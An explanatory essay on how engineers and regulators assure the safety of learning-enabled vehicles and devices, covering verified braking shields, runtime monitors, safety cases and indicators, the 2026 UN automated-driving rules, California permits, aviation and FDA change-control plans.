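The first two terms are the distance the train covers before the next decision, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 m/s, with one second between decisions, an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and brakes that deliver 1 m/s², the total is 230 metres. If the train has less room than that, the shield brakes. Engineers can prove once, using proof software, that the train never passes the point, whatever the controller chooses. A company could then retrain the controller every week without a new proof.

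The shield can also learn. If the designers can guarantee only 0.7 m/s² of braking, the shield has to forbid acceleration with less than 320 metres to go. Once measurements show that the brakes deliver at least 0.9 m/s², it can allow acceleration until 254 metres remain. The method of Feng and colleagues relaxes the limit only as the statistical bounds on the controlled system tighten, so learning lets the train go faster without weakening the proof. Because the bounds are statistical, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

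This requires the plant to stay constant instead of the controller. In this version of the train, the relation between commanded and actual acceleration is unknown but fixed, so wet leaves on the rails would invalidate the earlier measurements. Feng and colleagues also handle the slope of the track, which does change, by assuming a limit on how fast it changes. Suppose measurements show that the slope adds at most 0.10 m/s² at one point, and that this can change by at most 0.001 m/s² per metre. Fifty metres further on, it adds at most 0.15 m/s². The bound from the old measurement loosens at a known rate, so the shield can keep using it. An assessor seldom has a comparable limit on how much a software update can change a failure rate.

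### A monitor that suits one controller

A common plan for learning vehicles is to measure separately how often the controller gets into dangerous situations and what share of them a safety monitor stops from becoming accidents. Multiplying the rate of dangerous situations by the share the monitor misses gives the accident rate. After an update, the company remeasures only the controller. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution "illusory" because the monitor's share depends on which dangerous situations the controller creates. In their simulation, a conventional monitor used laser measurements to trigger emergency braking, and further training could make the car less safe. The table compares the controller before and after more training.

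| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Earlier | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Standard | Later | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Earlier | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Later | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Across the study's four traffic levels, the car averaged 0.154 crashes per kilometre with the earlier controller and 0.174 with the later one. An assessor who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low. These crash rates are far higher than a commercial product's, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect can occur. But that possibility is enough to undermine a claim that a changed vehicle is "no worse" when the evidence covers only its controller.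 They conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and monitor together after every change.

Adding a monitor to a given controller is still one of the best grounds for claiming improvement, because the monitor can only remove failures unless it causes new ones. The claim becomes harder to support when the controller also changes. Some monitors also depend on the controller more directly. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a confidence score that a network learns along with its task, and warn that any change to the network requires a new alarm threshold. Another score measures how easily small changes to the input alter the network's answer. It treats the network as a black box, so it suits systems that are updated regularly.

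One reply to Terrosi and colleagues is to use the monitor's lowest success rate across types of danger instead of its average. Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of collisions with stopped vehicles and 40% of those with crossing pedestrians. If 70% of the controller's dangers involve stopped vehicles and the rest involve pedestrians, the monitor prevents 75% overall. If training removes most of the stopped-vehicle dangers, so that they make up only 30% of those left, the monitor prevents 55%. Whatever the mix, it prevents at least 40%, so an assessor can safely use that figure for every version of the controller. This requires a complete list of dangers, with types narrow enough that the monitor's success rate within each one stays the same when the controller changes.

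A proof like the one for the train is a stronger answer. The simulated monitor had to recognise a danger that already existed and brake in the last two seconds, and it sometimes failed. The shield blocks any action that would leave the train unable to stop, so within its model it misses no dangers, whatever the controller does. Roads are harder to model than railway tracks, though, and how often a vehicle meets situations outside the model still depends on how it drives. A van that learns to pass closer to parked cars leaves less room for a pedestrian who steps out between them, even if its shield works exactly as proved.

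## How standards and regulators use evidence from operation

A regulator has to decide whether to approve a van for the first time, allow it on more roads, let it keep operating, or withdraw it, even if nobody can calculate its accident rate precisely. A first approval has to rely on tests, analysis and the record of earlier systems, because the van has no record of its own. When the company later asks to enter a new town, its log covers only the town where the van has already operated.

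Regulators need much less data to withdraw approval than to grant it. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet averages at most one serious crash per 10 million miles takes 30 million miles without a serious crash. But if the fleet has three serious crashes in its first million miles, the regulator can already reject the claim, because a fleet that met the limit would have three or more that early only about once in 6,500 times.

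### Attaching a threshold to a claim

A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "this van is safe enough for this town", into narrower ones until a test, an analysis or data can support each one. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, links these claims to operation through safety performance indicators, which are measurable quantities with thresholds. A breach of a threshold shows that the claim is wrong, however good the evidence for it looked before release. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes such indicators as a way to check whether a safety case's assumptions hold.

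Suppose the delivery van's safety case includes the claim that the van can stop from 36 km/h for pedestrians at crossings. The limiter on the van's brake estimate guarantees a stop within about 26 metres if the brakes' true value stays above 0.07. A half-second delay adds 5 metres, so the company requires the van to detect people from 35 metres away.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | First month |
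|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes' true value never falls below 0.07 | Lowest value measured at any stop | 0.07 | 0.066 |
| The van detects at least 99.9% of pedestrians at crossings from 35 metres or more | Share of late detections | 1 in 1,000 | 34 in 20,000 |

The brake claim uses the word "never", so one reliable measurement that contradicts it is enough to disprove it. Engineers can then work out which other claims depended on it. If the true value is 0.066, the guaranteed deceleration falls to 1.8 m/s² and the stopping distance rises to 28 metres, or 33 metres including the delay. The van can still stop within 35 metres, but the company needs a new, better-supported limit on how weak the brakes can get.

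The detection claim is statistical, so the company has to decide beforehand how many late detections in a month count as a breach. A van that just met the claim would average 20 in a month of 20,000 encounters. It would have 34 or more in only about 0.3% of months, so with 34 the claim is probably false. A count of 24 would also exceed the threshold, but chance alone would produce at least that many in about a fifth of months. If the company chose 29, a van exactly at the limit would set off a false alarm in about 3% of months.

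A breach may be harmless, because the van may approach most crossings at 20 km/h, where it needs less than 35 metres. A month without a breach doesn't prove the claim either, because the log leaves out pedestrians the van never detected. Schubert and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with a prototype vehicle at a crossing. The vehicle can't directly measure the probability that it will miss a pedestrian, so they suggest monitoring substitutes such as the perception software's own uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the vehicle's speed. Someone then has to show that these substitutes change when detection gets worse.

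### Updating the safety case

If engineers connect enough indicators to a safety case, they can revise it after release, while the system is in use. Schubert and colleagues cite several proposals of this kind, including the "dynamic assurance cases" of Asaadi and colleagues, which evaluate safety properties continuously during operation. A small example is the aircraft that, when confidence drops, withdraws the claim that it is near the runway's centre line.

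The main attraction for a frequently updated system is that engineers need to reopen only the claims an update affects. If the perception software changes, they reopen the claim about detecting pedestrians, but the evidence about brake strength still applies. To do this, engineers need an accurate record of which claims depend on which parts of the system. This record is hardest to keep for a single neural network that does everything from perception to steering, because any retraining could affect almost every claim about driving.

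Live data can only update claims that someone has written into the safety case. If the X-15's safety case had contained no claim about electrical noise from a wingtip probe, it would have had no indicator for that noise either. A good record can also make people less inclined to look for missing claims. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years.

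Other critics doubt that safety cases are much use to regulators. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, warned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that without independent assessment a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which manufacturers alone decide whether their vehicles are safe enough. The main US car industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), argued that rules about a manufacturer's internal processes don't set a minimum level of safety, and that the result depends on the judgement of the people involved, even with third-party review. Numerical thresholds partly answer both objections, since outsiders can check whether the van exceeded one in 1,000. But the manufacturer usually chooses the threshold, and outsiders still have to judge whether it is strict enough.

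### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems that do all the driving. The rules come in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. It is binding, and participating countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries including the United States, Canada and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

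Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the contracting parties on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The United States supported the global text, but the law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considered it almost certain that the country would not copy it into its own regulations. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may cover topics such as safety cases and continuous safety monitoring.

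Manufacturers must submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They also need an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures for controlling risk over the vehicle's whole life. Simulation, track tests and road driving must all support the safety case. In the January draft, authorities could ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests if the evidence did not convince them.

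Operational evidence therefore supplements tests under these rules rather than replacing them. But the tests have a different role from those in older vehicle regulations. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. The explanation appears in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

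The rules require a level of safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver" but give no number for it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that the draft neither defined this baseline nor explained how to demonstrate equivalence. The choice of baseline greatly affects the results drawn from operational evidence. For example, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to average human drivers. If competent, careful drivers had such crashes half as often as average drivers, the reduction relative to them would be 64%. There is no agreed way to measure the crash rate of competent, careful drivers.

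Mondaq also lists a "prohibition on self-modifying AI" among the main requirements. On this description, a vehicle can't retrain its own driving network on the road. A company can still retrain the software centrally and send out an update, but has to keep its safety case valid for the new version. It's less clear whether the prohibition covers a single number such as the van's brake estimate, since cars have long contained simple self-adjusting components that few people would call AI.

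### What manufacturers have to report

Once the vehicles are in use, manufacturers must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report to the authorities. The January draft had three levels of reporting, which Consumer Reports summarised and supported. Manufacturers would notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and report periodically on wider trends.

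Two of the draft's reporting thresholds were an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the injury threshold could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. It also pointed out that a very minor collision can leave an automated car unable to drive by slightly damaging a sensor. Such reports would still be useful if readers could separate them by severity, but a simple total would count minor collisions and serious crashes together.

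The rules also cover some failures in which nobody is hurt. If a vehicle can't continue safely, it should bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", usually by stopping, and the manufacturer must report any failure to do so. A proposal from the engineering body SAE, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), notes that this item doesn't require a report if the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. For example, a van that detects weak brakes and stops on a level crossing would not count as a failure under this item.

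Manufacturers are expected to use what they learn to revise their analysis of hazards. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a May 2026 proposal for the official guidance says that they should analyse every occurrence, but that the analysis need not lead to corrective action. This is sensible if another driver ran into a stationary vehicle, but in less clear cases the manufacturer makes the initial judgement about its own product.

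Consumer Reports also wanted manufacturers to report how far their vehicles had driven with the system engaged. A regulator that receives only the number of crashes can't tell a fleet with three crashes in a million miles from one with three in ten million.

In October 2026, as work on the rules continued after the vote, the European Commission presented research on possible safety performance indicators. The research used records of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time-to-collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

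These scores are less impressive when crashes are rare. A measure that scores 0.883 might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one in 25,000 flagged stretches does. An authority could still use the measure to notice that a fleet's driving had changed, but not to decide whether a particular event was dangerous. The link between the measure and crashes may also differ for automated vehicles.

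### California's permits

California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering vehicles to the public. Experience at one stage supports the application for the next. An application for driverless testing includes counts of system failures and hard braking, which have replaced disengagement reports.

An early stage can include far too little driving to prove that the next stage is safe. Suppose a company has driven 50,000 miles with safety drivers and without a collision. The $3/n$ upper bound on its collision rate is 60 per million miles, about 15 times the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figure of 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles for human drivers. The company would need about 740,000 miles without a collision to lower the bound to 4.06. The safety drivers may also have prevented collisions that the software would have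 caused.

The stages make more sense as a way to limit harm while evidence accumulates. A small driverless fleet can reveal a serious fault before thousands of vehicles have it, and the state can send a company back to an earlier stage. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month, the state said Cruise had misrepresented safety information and suspended its permits for driverless testing and public service, but let it continue testing with safety drivers.

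Cruise's car caused further injury during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, which shows why a report that a vehicle reached a safe stop should also describe what happened on the way. This one event had shown that the software could respond to a trapped pedestrian by driving on, so the suspension didn't depend on an estimate of Cruise's crash rate. Here too, evidence from operation supplements the required tests, and the state can use it to end a permission as well as to extend one.

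### Aircraft that may not learn in service

Aviation authorities approve a defined design, and the manufacturer needs approval for changes to it. This process is poorly suited to a controller that keeps modifying itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" systems, which are fixed before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing during operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance of the same year covers only models frozen by the time of approval, so it excludes those that learn in service.

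The European guidance still asks applicants to decide which data the aircraft should record and to use those data to keep checking the safety assessment. These data supplement the evidence for approval, since the developer must already have shown that the frozen model meets its requirements. If the data reveal a problem, the developer can train a new model but must get the change approved before aircraft use the model.

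Aviation has a well-established practice of using operational evidence to extend permission. Twin-engine airliners may fly far from the nearest airport only if their engines are reliable enough. For routes up to 180 minutes from an airport, the US standard allows at most 0.02 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours across the world fleet. A shutdown is a surrogate for the much rarer loss of both engines. On a ten-hour flight at that rate, the chance that one engine stops is about one in 2,500. If the engines fail independently, the chance that the other also stops within the next three hours is about one in 17,000, so both would stop on roughly one flight in 40 million.

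The calculation is wrong if both engines can fail for the same reason, such as contaminated fuel or a maintenance mistake made on both, so the authorities also examine the design and the airline's procedures. The method works well because shutdowns are easy to count and thousands of similar engines provide data. It also helps that the engines don't learn, whereas a fleet of vans that gets new software every week can change its behavior with each update.

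### Medical devices with changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan when they apply for approval of a medical device. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. A plan describes the intended changes to the device, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA's guidance on AI software covers both automatic and manual changes, and allows for devices that adapt to a particular hospital.

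Suppose a program detects bleeding in brain scans, and its maker wants to retrain it on scans from the hospitals that use it. The plan might require each new version to find at least 90% of bleeds in a test set that the developers never use for training. A version that finds only 88% could not be put into use, even if doctors say they like it. Extending the program to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and require a new application.

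In this arrangement, operational data are used to train the device and can show that it has become less accurate. The plan removes the need for repeated applications to the regulator, but each new version still has to pass a test, and the test has to be large enough. If a version finds 276 of 300 bleeds, it scores 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 88% to 95%, so the maker can't yet be confident that the true detection rate is above 90%. Reusing the same 300 scans for every release would gradually favour versions that happen to suit those scans.

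Developers can run a new version of medical imaging software on thousands of stored scans. Its answers don't change the scans, so this largely avoids the open-loop problem that silent running has in a van. The van's brake estimate is closer to the FDA's model than the van's driving software is, because engineers can check the limiter's whole range in advance.

Some officials want an arrangement like the FDA's for AI in cars. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed to a UN working group that companies should have an audited AI management system covering data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid approving a vehicle again whenever its model changes. The FDA agrees in advance on particular changes and the test each must pass, whereas this proposal would regulate the company's procedures. An authority would therefore have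 less assurance about any single update, and would depend more on data from the road to find a bad one.
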